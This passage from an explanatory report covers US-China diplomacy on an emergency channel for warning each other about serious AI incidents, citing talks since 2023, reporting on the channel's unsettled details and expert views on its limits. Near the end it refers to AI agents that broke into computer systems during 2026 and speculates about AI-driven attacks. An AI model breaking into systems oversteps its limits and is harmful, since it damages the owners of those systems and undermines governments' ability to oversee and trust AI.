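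The two governments had been discussing an emergency channel since at least May, so the July break-in does not fully explain the dialogue. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about such a channel at talks in California in 2023. When delegations met in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The governments therefore agreed in principle on a way to warn each other only after about three years and at least two alarms.

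They had not settled how it would work. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported on 28 September that the White House had given no starting date and had not specified which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Even this modest arrangement may depend on new national rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

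On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue was now established. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still setting up the warning channel. These arrangements roughly match the second of Scher and colleagues' six stages, but without the annual reports or the advance notice of large training runs.

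Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any restraint harder to negotiate.

The events of 2026 are only a partial test of what a crisis could achieve. The agents broke into computer systems but did not cause visible harm like that of Chernobyl or the attacks of September 2001. A disaster on that scale might make governments far more willing to accept limits. It might also lead each government to blame the other, especially if neither could tell whether an AI-driven attack had been an accident.
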